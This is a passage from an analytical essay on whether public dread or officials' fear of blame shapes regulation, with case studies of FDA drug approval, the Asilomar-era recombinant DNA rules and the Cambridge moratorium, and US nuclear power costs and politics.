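Critics called the resulting delay the "drug lag". Henninger cites research at Tufts University which found that 72 per cent of the 46 new drugs the FDA approved in 1985 and 1986 had been available abroad, on average 5.5 years earlier. Beta blockers, which doctors give to heart attack patients, reached the United States in 1976, nine years after Europe, mainly because the FDA worried about tumours. Critics estimated that the drugs saved 10,000 lives a year or more. But thalidomide had shown that an early launch abroad is not always an advantage.

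### Which drugs get through faster

If officials fear blame, they should move faster when people are likely to notice a delay. Carpenter tested this in a 2002 paper in the *American Journal of Political Science*, using FDA review times and controlling for many clinical factors. Reviews were shorter when the disease received more media coverage and when the richest patient organisation for that disease had more money. Changes in the party or ideology of Congress and the president made no apparent difference.

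Asthma caused more deaths and hospital stays than arthritis, yet the FDA took longer to approve asthma drugs, according to Carpenter in the Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002). He attributed this to people with arthritis tending to be older, richer and more politically active. But he also found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases that required more time in hospital, which suggests that officials respond to real harm as well as to publicity.

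The media result may instead arise because journalists write more about diseases for which a promising treatment is on the way, and reviewers hurry those treatments for medical reasons that the controls did not fully capture. Some of the delay that looks like fear may also come from a shortage of reviewers. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff.

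Client politics is a weaker explanation. Large companies did get faster approvals, but Carpenter, Feinstein and their co-authors analysed 766 drugs and found no consistent sign that political clout was the reason. They traced up to 70 per cent of the advantage to the FDA's familiarity with large firms and to those firms being early to offer a drug for a disease.

### AIDS and the pressure for speed

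People with AIDS in the 1980s feared delayed drug approval more than mistaken approval. On 12 October 1988 a large group of activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters, chanting "No more deaths!" Other activists smuggled in unapproved drugs from Mexico and disrupted scientific conferences. People who might die waiting for a drug were now protesting in public and appearing on the news. *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* quotes a speaker who said that FDA officials had not realised "they were protecting people to death".

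The demonstration cannot explain the FDA's most famous fast approval, that of AZT, the first AIDS drug. The agency had already cleared it in 1987, within two years of its being shown to work against the virus. Earlier research by Dranove and Meltzer, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, found that the FDA was approving drugs for important diseases faster well before AIDS, and so before AIDS activists pressed it for speed.

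The FDA's reviews after AZT are better evidence that pressure mattered. Political pressure and fundraising for AIDS drugs fell considerably, and until 1992 the FDA took longer to review later AIDS drugs than it had taken to review AZT, even though the disease was still deadly and some of the later drugs were arguably better. Having one treatment may have made the next less medically urgent, but the timing also fits an agency responding to pressure from patients.

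In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval. A company could now win early approval by showing that its drug affected a surrogate endpoint (BioSpace, *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*). A surrogate endpoint is a measure, such as a laboratory result, that is expected to predict whether patients will benefit. The company then had to confirm the benefit in a later trial.

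Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in the same year. Reviews had averaged about two and a half years since 1980. Under the Act, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency was expected to work faster in return. Olson (2002), in *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*, traces the law to complaints from AIDS activists, other patient groups and the companies themselves. Fear of AIDS was not the only cause, since the companies lost money with every month of delay. But it did help to loosen the rules, contrary to the strong claim that public fear makes rules stricter.

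Faster reviews also brought risks. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard review deadline to ten months, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Carpenter and two colleagues found that approvals clustered in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those two months were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, the Harvard Gazette reported. The researchers later corrected their figures, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

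### Vioxx and the law of 2007

Merck withdrew its popular painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after evidence that it significantly increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA had approved Vioxx five years earlier, so the agency's critics could again point to people harmed by a drug it had approved.

The FDA seems to have become more cautious even before Congress changed the law. In an "approvable" letter, the agency told a company that it would approve a drug only after further conditions were met. A researcher at Tufts found 35 of these letters between 2001 and 2004, causing an average delay of 20 months. Pharmaceutical Executive counted 36 between January 2006 and October 2007. The magazine could not tell whether officials had raised their safety standards or were waiting for the political controversy to pass. Weaker applications could also have produced more letters.

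*Arbiter of science* (2012), which examined 839 approvals between 1990 and 2004, found another sign of caution. Companies with a high scientific reputation got faster approvals, and their advantage grew after a major drug withdrawal. A reviewer worried about blame might well prefer an applicant whose approval would be easy to defend, but so might a reviewer who was merely less certain about safety.

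Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which let the FDA require companies to study a drug after approval, order safety changes to its label and impose plans for managing its risks. These powers addressed dangers like that of Vioxx, which became clear only after millions of people had taken the drug. *Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions* (Nachlis, 2018) shows that earlier drug scares had mostly strengthened the checks before a drug went on sale and left the FDA with weak powers once it was on the market.

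The 2007 law's timing was partly due to the drug companies' user fees, which were about to expire. Congress passed the new powers as part of the bill to renew them. Real harm and distrust explain the law better than public dread, which is a poor description of the reaction to Vioxx. Heart attacks are a familiar danger, and many people were angry at Merck and the FDA without fearing medicines in general.

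### Approval standards in 2026

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that the agency would normally require one pivotal trial for a new drug, backed by confirmatory evidence, instead of two. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out that Congress had permitted this since 1997. Many recent drugs, especially cancer drugs, had already reached the market that way, and BioCentury's *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) suggested that the agency was announcing something it already did. Former senior FDA officials still criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy, according to Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026).

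Days later the FDA issued draft guidance for treatments designed for individual patients (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). Companies still need the agency's approval before selling a new drug, but officials have become more flexible about the evidence they will accept.

### Blame compared with dread

Officials' fear of blame explains the FDA's strictness in applying the law better than public dread does. The agency stayed cautious for decades, even though scares about medicines came in bursts. Unlike dread of new medicines, fear of blame can also explain why officials hurried AIDS drugs, since delay had become the mistake they would be blamed for.

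This flexibility is also a weakness, because someone can attribute slow decisions to fear of blame for a bad drug and fast ones to fear of blame for a delay. Researchers can test the explanation only if, before looking at the decision, they measure which mistake would attract more attention. Carpenter's use of media coverage and patient groups comes closest to this, but it does not measure what officials feared.

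Nor is blame fully separate from dread. Nachlis argues that regulators' preference for one mistake over the other followed from public opinion.

Blame explains the laws themselves less well. The efficacy rule of 1962 came from a bill about drug prices, and patients and companies together pushed for the faster reviews of 1992. The 2026 policy also fits this explanation poorly, because the officials who lowered the default standard put their own names to the change, so Congress would know whom to question if a drug approved on one trial turned out to be harmful.

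## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1986

Recombinant DNA alarmed people before it had hurt anyone, so it is one of the few technologies where researchers can separate the effect of fear on regulation from the effect of harm.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often from different species. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA at particular points with restriction enzymes, some of which leave "cohesive" ends that stick to other pieces. They could attach a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copied the gene as it multiplied. The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which lives in the human gut. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had used a plasmid to give *E. coli* working genes for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline, according to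 the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### The scientists' alarm

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry a bacterial gene into animal cells. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters. It had also contaminated some batches of polio vaccine, and a survey in 1961–62 found antibodies to it in many vaccinated people. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object. Pollack feared that *E. coli* might pick up the hybrid DNA and carry tumour genes into people's intestines. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg postponed the work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

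Laboratory habits made the worry more reasonable. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with a cotton plug as the only barrier.

In June 1973 most of the scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Writing for them, Singer and Soll (1973) warned that some hybrid DNA molecules were "potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. They asked the academy to set up a study committee, and it chose Berg to lead one.

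His committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Because *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, the committee feared that the new genes might spread widely and perhaps cause more cancer. It acknowledged that this concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

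Scientists everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine. But Fogleman (1987) reports in *Regulating Science* that James Watson, who had signed the letter, later said it was based on emotion instead of data. The proposal surprised specialists in infectious disease, as it came mostly from biochemists and geneticists. When epidemiologists and medical microbiologists joined the discussion, they found that its proponents had overstated the risks. Fear did play a part in the pause, but it was the fear of a small group of experts.

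### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most work on recombinant DNA could resume under safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out their main principle, that the containment of each experiment should match its estimated risk. They wanted the safeguards to be strictest at first and expected to revise them as they learned more.

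For example, the participants thought that random pieces of DNA from warm-blooded animals might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. They therefore wanted scientists to copy such DNA only in laboratories equipped for moderate risk, and only in bacteria that grew poorly outside the laboratory. They recommended fewer precautions for DNA from cold-blooded animals, unless the animal made something dangerous, such as a toxin. They also wanted to postpone some experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

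On 23 June 1976, the NIH released detailed guidelines based on these principles. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3.

| Level | What the NIH required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets |
| P3 | A laboratory kept at lower air pressure than its surroundings |
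| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to colonise the bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety scientists had confirmed by feeding it to animals |

The NIH could withdraw funding from an institution that broke the rules, but it had no such power over companies. By 1983 it had used this sanction only once, according to *Federal Regulation of Emerging Genetic Technologies* (McGarity and Bayer, 1983).

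The public became alarmed later than the scientists. According to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers paid little attention to recombinant DNA before Asilomar and then ran scare headlines. The pause and the principles of containment fail the timing test for both the strong and the weak claim, because they came before there was much public fear.

Scientists may still have been responding to the public fear they expected. Berg told the Asilomar meeting that if scientists did not regulate themselves, somebody else would. Fogleman adds that the NIH instructed the drafters of the guidelines to show that scientists were willing to regulate themselves and were not acting out of self-interest. The guidelines may have been stricter than the drafters thought the risk required. This motive resembles the FDA's fear of blame more than public dread, since the NIH and its scientists were protecting their reputation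 and their freedom to do research.

### The Cambridge moratorium

In 1976 Harvard planned to renovate a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for P3 research, and some of its biologists objected. The city council held a hearing on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople (MIT, *Hypothetical Risk*, 1976). He also warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein".

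The next month, in front of an overflowing crowd, the council voted for a three-month moratorium and later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to suspend P3 work while a citizens' board studied the question.

The board recommended letting the research go ahead. On 7 February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. It adopted most of the board's recommendations in an ordinance that passed by nine votes to none, with Vellucci voting for it.

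The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance No. 874* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including companies. It banned experiments that the NIH considered too hazardous for P3 and EK2 containment. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure of their laboratory. Institutions had to test new organisms for antibiotic resistance and try to find out whether bacteria from the experiments were surviving in workers' intestines. A new city committee would review every proposal, and each institution's own safety committee had to include a member of the community.

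Some of these provisions clearly address what people feared. For example, the ordinance required P2 and P3 laboratories to be free of rodents and insects. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the project, had complained that the proposed building was full of ants he thought nobody could get rid of (The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban*). But the city took most of its technical rules from the NIH, and Time described the result as "only slightly more strict". Public alarm stopped some research for about half a year and gave residents a say in the rules, but it had much less influence on what the rules required.

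### Other places

*Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) lists five other municipalities that adopted rules: Amherst and Waltham in Massachusetts, Berkeley and Emeryville in California, and Princeton in New Jersey. Ann Arbor, Michigan, discussed rules but did not adopt any. Maryland and New York passed state laws, while California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Wisconsin debated them.

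Without surveys, nobody can tell whether people in the places that acted were more frightened than people elsewhere. Several of the towns on the list had major universities, so they may have acted because the research was happening there.

The response abroad is more informative. A British working party reported to Parliament in January 1975, before Asilomar. The European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientific body, had an advisory committee on recombinant DNA from 1975 to 1980 (*Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). Maxine Singer, who had co-written the 1973 letter, told California legislators that every country able to do the experiments had begun taking precautions after Asilomar, although nobody had shown that the experiments could produce a hazardous organism (Singer 1977). A plausible explanation is that scientists in these countries knew each other, read the same journals and had discussed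 the same risks. It is unlikely that the public in all these countries became equally frightened at the same time.

### The failed bills of 1977 and 1978

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy "in private". In 1975 he introduced a bill to create a commission that would study new biomedical research. The Senate passed the bill in May 1976, but the House did not.

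The NIH guidelines, meant as a compromise, led to more bills. Spivak and colleagues count 14 distinct bills between the guidelines' release and the end of 1978. Some would have set up study commissions, and others would have required licences and punished violations with fines or prison. One reason for a law was that the guidelines did not bind companies. Kennedy's new bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day (Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*). Six of the commission's 11 members would have been non-biologists.

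Scientists had at first wanted a federal law, preferring one national standard to different restrictions in every town. *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* (Fields) reports that many of them urged Congress to set uniform rules in the spring of 1977. But Kennedy's bill threatened to put non-biologists in charge, and scientists also feared that Congress would let states and cities impose stricter limits or bans. Sullivan noted at the time, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, that some of the people who had first raised the alarm were now lobbying against the toughest provisions.

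New evidence strengthened their case. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had favoured strict controls, wrote to the NIH in April 1977 to say that his own research had changed his mind. Other studies found that the bacteria used in these experiments were unlikely to infect people or to pass DNA to organisms that could. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that autumn.

The House bill ran into trouble over whether federal law should override local rules. Harvard, which had just been through the Cambridge moratorium, lobbied hard for an override and withdrew its support for the bill when an amendment weakened that provision. Harley Staggers, the committee chairman, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill (The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*). Congressional staff said the draft contained procedural errors, and Representative Paul Rogers, the original sponsor, wrote an alternative.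 In March 1978 the committee approved a bill that included an override (Chira, in *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*), but it never became law.

This looks like client politics. Researchers and universities were well organised and had a great deal to lose, while the people who might have gained from stricter rules were scattered. The lobbyists used the new evidence, so the effect of the lobbying is hard to separate from the effect of the evidence. The promise of the technology may have helped too. In September 1978 Genentech announced that scientists had used recombinant DNA to make human insulin. Spivak and colleagues suggest that benefits like this, together with weak demand for regulation, outweighed the concerns of a few prominent legislators.

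The bills' supporters also never had a disaster like the elixir deaths of 1937 to point to. The closest equivalent was the news in 1977 that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, had broken the rules by copying the insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Nobody had been hurt, but senators questioned the scientists and the director of the NIH at a hostile hearing that November.

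The weak claim fits these events well. Public alarm helped put recombinant DNA on the agenda of Congress, which held hearings and considered several serious bills, and organised interests then helped decide what happened to those bills. The strong claim fits less well, because it implies that Congress would have passed a law, and it did not.

### Looser rules

The guidelines allowed for amendments, and the NIH gradually made them as the evidence improved. In 1981 an NIH panel considered ending almost all the requirements for most kinds of recombinant DNA research. McGarity and Bayer report that many people wrote in to support mandatory controls. The NIH relaxed the requirements instead of ending them. Maryland repealed its law in 1982.

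Some people were still worried. At a Boston city council hearing, residents opposed to the research called Harvard scientists "puppets of the profit motive" (The Harvard Crimson's *Boston Residents Blast DNA Research*). Fogleman writes that loosening the guidelines made the public more suspicious, because scientists seemed to be changing their minds just as they made lucrative deals with industry. These objections sound more like distrust than fear of an epidemic, and they did not stop the NIH from loosening the rules.

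The rules were probably easier to loosen because they were mostly guidelines, which the NIH could change without waiting for Congress. A licensing law, by contrast, would have created a commission with its own staff and powers. Cambridge had made loosening a little harder. Its ordinance adopted any changes the NIH made, but the city's committee had to approve moving an experiment to a lower level of containment.

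On the strictness test, expert estimates of the risk explain the rules better than either dread or measured harm. The rules were strict when scientists knew little and became looser as they learned more. Measured harm was zero throughout, so it cannot explain why the NIH imposed such strict rules in 1976. Dread does not explain the whole course of the rules either, since public alarm was high in 1977 but Congress did not pass a law.

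### The 1986 Coordinated Framework

By the early 1980s, companies wanted to use engineered organisms in factories and release them outdoors, which the original guidelines were not designed for. McGarity and Bayer recommended that existing agencies assess the risks first, and that Congress pass a new law only if existing laws proved inadequate.

The White House took a similar approach in its Coordinated Framework for the regulation of biotechnology, which it proposed in 1984 and revised in 1986. It divided the work among existing agencies under existing laws instead of creating a new regulator. The FDA dealt with food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture with plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with pesticides and certain microbes. The 1986 policy also said that regulators should look at the risks of a product, such as whether a plant was toxic or likely to become a weed,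 not at the technique used to make it (Issues in Science and Technology's *Give Genetic Engineering Some Breathing Room*). Fogleman thought the arrangement satisfied nobody, because Congress had written the laws for finished products, not for research. She wanted a single agency to oversee the research.

Henry Miller, a physician and former FDA official, argues that the agencies ignored the principle and kept singling out genetic engineering. In *Tales of Woe* (2019), he calls the NIH guidelines the "original sin" of biotechnology regulation because they applied to a technique regardless of what scientists made with it. A breeder could alter a plant's genes at random with radiation or chemicals without facing similar restrictions.

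Miller's best example is a bacterium called "ice-minus". A harmless microbe that lives on many plants makes a protein that helps frost to form. In the early 1980s scientists removed the gene for the protein and planned to spray the altered bacteria on small plots of potatoes and strawberries, hoping the bacteria would displace the ordinary kind. The EPA classified the altered bacteria as a pesticide because it considered the ordinary kind a pest. Miller objected that by the same reasoning the agency could regulate dustbin lids, because they keep out raccoons.

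He also cites an industry survey that put the average cost of bringing a new engineered crop trait to market between 2008 and 2012 at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory testing and registration. Large companies can afford this more easily than universities and small firms. *Why Government Is the Problem (and What to Do about It)* goes further, accusing big agricultural companies of supporting regulation to keep out smaller competitors. The evidence for that motive is mixed. One example it gives is a trade association that endorsed a strict North Carolina law on field trials in the mid-1980s, but an official of the association privately said the group had wanted to stand out from a rival association.

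Miller says that nobody has documented any harm to human health or an ecosystem from genetic engineering in nearly half a century. The early rules may have prevented some accidents, so the experiments on risk and the long record after the rules were loosened are better evidence that the danger was small. Scientists did not have that evidence in 1975, so Miller's objection is much stronger against rules that agencies kept or added after it became available.

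Berg defended the early caution on the grounds that it delayed research only briefly and did a lot to ease public concern. The delay was short for most experiments, and the NIH loosened its rules. The effect on public trust is harder to establish. Scare headlines followed Asilomar, and loosening the guidelines made some people more suspicious. But Cambridge, which had held some of the angriest hearings in the country, became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Cambridge Day credits the city's ordinance for the boom, and clear local rules may well have reassured residents and investors, though having Harvard and MIT nearby must have helped too. Whatever trust the early caution earned did not prevent later disputes over genetically modified food.

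## Nuclear power from the 1970s to 2026

American utilities had almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors by 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Yet people cite nuclear power more often than any other technology as proof that fear drives regulation, because it scores extremely high on survey measures of dread, has caused few deaths per unit of electricity, and stopped growing in the United States around the time of the accident.

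### Deaths per unit of electricity

Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) compares energy sources by how many deaths they cause per terawatt-hour through accidents and air pollution. A terawatt-hour is roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
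| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The fossil fuel figures come from European power stations with good pollution controls, so the world averages may be several times higher. The nuclear figure is based on the assumption that the 1986 Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine caused 433 deaths and the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused 2,314.

Radiation caused only one of the Fukushima deaths, that of a worker who developed lung cancer. The Japanese government attributes the other 2,313 to the stress and disruption of evacuation, according to Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* More than 160,000 people left their homes. The earthquake and tsunami that caused the accident had also wrecked the region, so it is uncertain how many deaths the evacuation itself caused and how many people would have died without it.

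Chernobyl's death toll is much more disputed. About 30 workers and firefighters died immediately or within weeks. Contaminated milk gave thousands of children thyroid cancer, which had killed 15 of them by 2005. Our World in Data estimates the total at 300 to 500. *The Chernobyl death toll*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, lists estimates from 9,000 deaths in the worst-affected parts of the former Soviet Union to 93,000 across Europe.

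The high estimates depend on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, in which every extra unit of radiation adds the same amount to a person's cancer risk, however small the dose:

extra cancer deaths = number of people × average dose × risk per unit of dose

By a common estimate, one rem of radiation, about what an American receives from natural sources in three years, raises the chance of dying of cancer by 1 in 2,000. The model predicts 500 deaths if a million people each receive one rem, and also if 100 million people each receive a hundredth of a rem. Estimates of deaths from Chernobyl therefore grow as analysts include more of Europe.

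Nobody can check these predictions by counting deaths. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors in the United States, cites an estimate that 20 per cent of Americans will die of solid cancers. In a population of a million that is 200,000 deaths, and chance or differences in smoking could easily hide another 500. In *Chernobyl at 40 years*, Gale (2026), a doctor who treated victims of the accident, calls the Chernobyl predictions "fundamentally unverifiable" and adds that most scientists accept the LNT model. One study found no more cancer in the parts of Ukraine nearest the reactor, and Our World in Data suggests on this basis that there may be a safe dose, but an effect too small to detect would produce the same finding.

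The dispute over Chernobyl's death toll hardly affects the comparison with fossil fuels. Even if the accident killed 93,000 people, nuclear power has caused roughly one death per terawatt-hour, about a third of the rate for gas and a twenty-fifth of the rate for coal.

The LNT model also underlies the requirement in American regulations that nuclear operators keep radiation exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The regulations limit a worker's dose to 5 rem a year, but if no dose is completely safe, staying under the limit is not enough. A plant whose workers receive 1 rem a year must therefore still consider more shielding or shorter shifts near the reactor. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts, recommended an early version of this principle in 1959, long before there was much opposition to nuclear power stations, but when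 people were already worried about fallout from weapons tests.

### The collapse in orders before Three Mile Island

Strict licensing also came early. From 1954, American companies needed federal permission to build a commercial reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated the industry, and a 1957 study for the commission estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. The industry thus had premarket approval from the start, based on expert forecasts, when few Americans opposed the industry.

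In July 1971 a federal appeals court agreed with opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the AEC was barely applying the National Environmental Policy Act, which had become law the year before. The AEC now had to weigh all the environmental effects of each plant, including the warm water it would discharge, and licensing largely stopped for about 18 months while the agency rewrote its procedures. Worried residents brought the case, but the judges were applying a law that Congress had written for every federal agency.

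Economic conditions then worsened for the industry. Utilities had planned for electricity use to keep growing by about seven per cent a year. After the oil crisis of 1973 it grew less than half as fast, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a plant that might take ten years to build. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. They cancelled dozens of earlier orders before March 1979, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

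Most Americans still supported nuclear power when orders for reactors dried up. Flynn's *Public Trust and the Future of Nuclear Power* cites Harris polls in which support fell from 63 per cent in 1975 to 30 per cent in 1988, while opposition rose from 19 to 61 per cent. The majority turned against nuclear power after the orders had dried up, whereas the strong claim requires public opposition to come first.

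A frightened minority could still have had a large effect. In *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain how. Until the late 1960s, the AEC, the industry and one pro-industry committee of Congress controlled nuclear policy, and most people saw reactors as a source of cheap, modern power. Some of the AEC's own experts then raised doubts about safety. Opponents took those doubts to courts, other congressional committees and state utility regulators, which had no particular loyalty to the industry. The resulting hearings and lawsuits produced more bad publicity, which drew in more institutions. In 1974 Congress split up the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC, and in 1977 it abolished the pro-industry committee.

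Baumgartner and Jones counted magazine articles and congressional hearings, and found that both had become critical of nuclear power well before 1979. Their account fits the 1970s better than mass fear alone does. But many of the critical articles could have been about cost or secrecy, and the counts don't show how many reactors the utilities would have cancelled anyway for lack of customers.

### Three Mile Island

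On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted. The accident killed nobody directly, and later studies found no clear link between it and long-term illness.

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It then required better training for operators, redesigned control rooms, more instruments, and emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. Most of these changes corrected faults that investigators had found. Public fear may have made the NRC act faster and demand more, but most of the requirements came from engineers.

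Emergency plans, by contrast, needed the cooperation of local officials, who answered to frightened voters. On Long Island, officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant. Its owner had spent 14 years and $5.5 billion building it and had obtained a federal operating licence, but New York State took the plant over to dismantle it. In California, voters closed the working Rancho Seco plant in a referendum. Both cases support the view that fear can stop a reactor, although the federal regulator stopped neither plant.

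According to Flynn, utilities cancelled, postponed or mothballed more than 100 units after the accident, having already spent over $15 billion on them. Interest rates reached record levels in the same period, and electricity was plentiful. The accident cannot have started the slump, but it may well have prolonged it by turning the public against any revival.

Chernobyl added less to American fears than one might expect. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compares surveys of two similar groups of graduate students in Pittsburgh, one taken a few weeks before the accident and the other a few weeks after. Average dread rose from 5.36 to 5.84 on a seven-point scale, but the second group was less convinced that a nuclear accident would be fatal. The groups had only 22 and 19 students, so the differences could be due to chance.

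### What made reactors expensive

If fear stopped nuclear power through regulation, it probably did so by making reactors unaffordable. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined the costs of 107 American plants. Costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Construction usually gets cheaper with practice, but the first plant was the cheapest for three of the four main designs.

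Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost increase for one common reactor design between 1976 and 1987 into 61 categories. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of it. The figures came from a government database, whose compilers in 1988 blamed the spread of safety rules, but also companies' reactions to them, repeated design changes, engineering work that started too late and low worker morale.

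These causes are hard to separate. When a rule changes during construction, engineers redo their drawings, and crews wait or tear out finished work. The same happens when a company starts building before finishing the design. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that the cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules.

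Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, tried to work out how much each party was to blame for the overruns. They compared two cost models for reactors of the same size, both opening in 1987. The well-run project cost $1.46 billion before interest and took 72 months, while the typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. Their model divides the cost difference, including interest, as follows.

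| Cause of the extra cost | Share |
|---|---|
| Redoing work | 47.7% |
| Low productivity on site | 30.1% |
| Extra interest | 18.2% |
| Late supplies | 4.0% |

In the model, the regulator accounts for 36.1 per cent of the cost of rework, or about 17 per cent of the total, excluding any part it played in low productivity or extra interest. But Forsyth and colleagues assumed that the regulator was to blame whenever work began on an incomplete design, so this is not an independent measurement. They also assumed an interest rate of four per cent, far below the rates of the 1980s, so the model understates the importance of borrowing.

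The two projects are informative even without the model. Both opened under the same regulator in the same year, but the typical one cost 74 per cent more than the other. Some of the gap may be due to luck, since a plant that was nearly finished when the rules changed had less to redo, but much of it was probably due to management.

Comparing countries is another way to isolate the effect of regulation. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States and more gently in France, but fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear power does not inevitably get more expensive. If so, national policy, including regulation, could be a cause of the American increase.

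Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the study had selected its data badly, included misleading early demonstration reactors and hidden the true cost of construction. Like most such studies, it used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. This is a serious omission because delay is one of the main ways that changing rules and bad management raise costs. The Korean figures are also weak support for such a broad conclusion. Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that independently verified costs from South Korea, Japan and China are mostly missing. Even if the figures are right, South Korea's success may not be due to lighter regulation, because it had one state-controlled utility building similar reactors repeatedly.

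Safety rules clearly raised American nuclear costs, and some of those rules followed the accident. But the evidence does not show that the rules caused most of the increase, and there is even less evidence that public dread did.

### Four countries after Chernobyl and Fukushima

Germany is the best case for the strong claim. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's 17 reactors. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it ordered the oldest to shut down, and in June parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023. Nothing about the German reactors had changed, and the tsunami that caused the accident could not have happened there.

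But the 2011 vote largely restored a nuclear phase-out that a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed into law in 2002. The Social Democrats had adopted the policy in 1986, after Chernobyl, but did not win power for another 12 years. Fukushima led Germany back to this policy at a time when the country already had a strong anti-nuclear party and an important state election was two weeks away.

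France kept building reactors after Chernobyl. After Fukushima, its regulator required stronger backup power and cooling, but the reactors stayed open. A 2015 law set a target of reducing nuclear power from about three-quarters of the country's electricity to half. The government postponed the target, and parliament abolished it in 2023.

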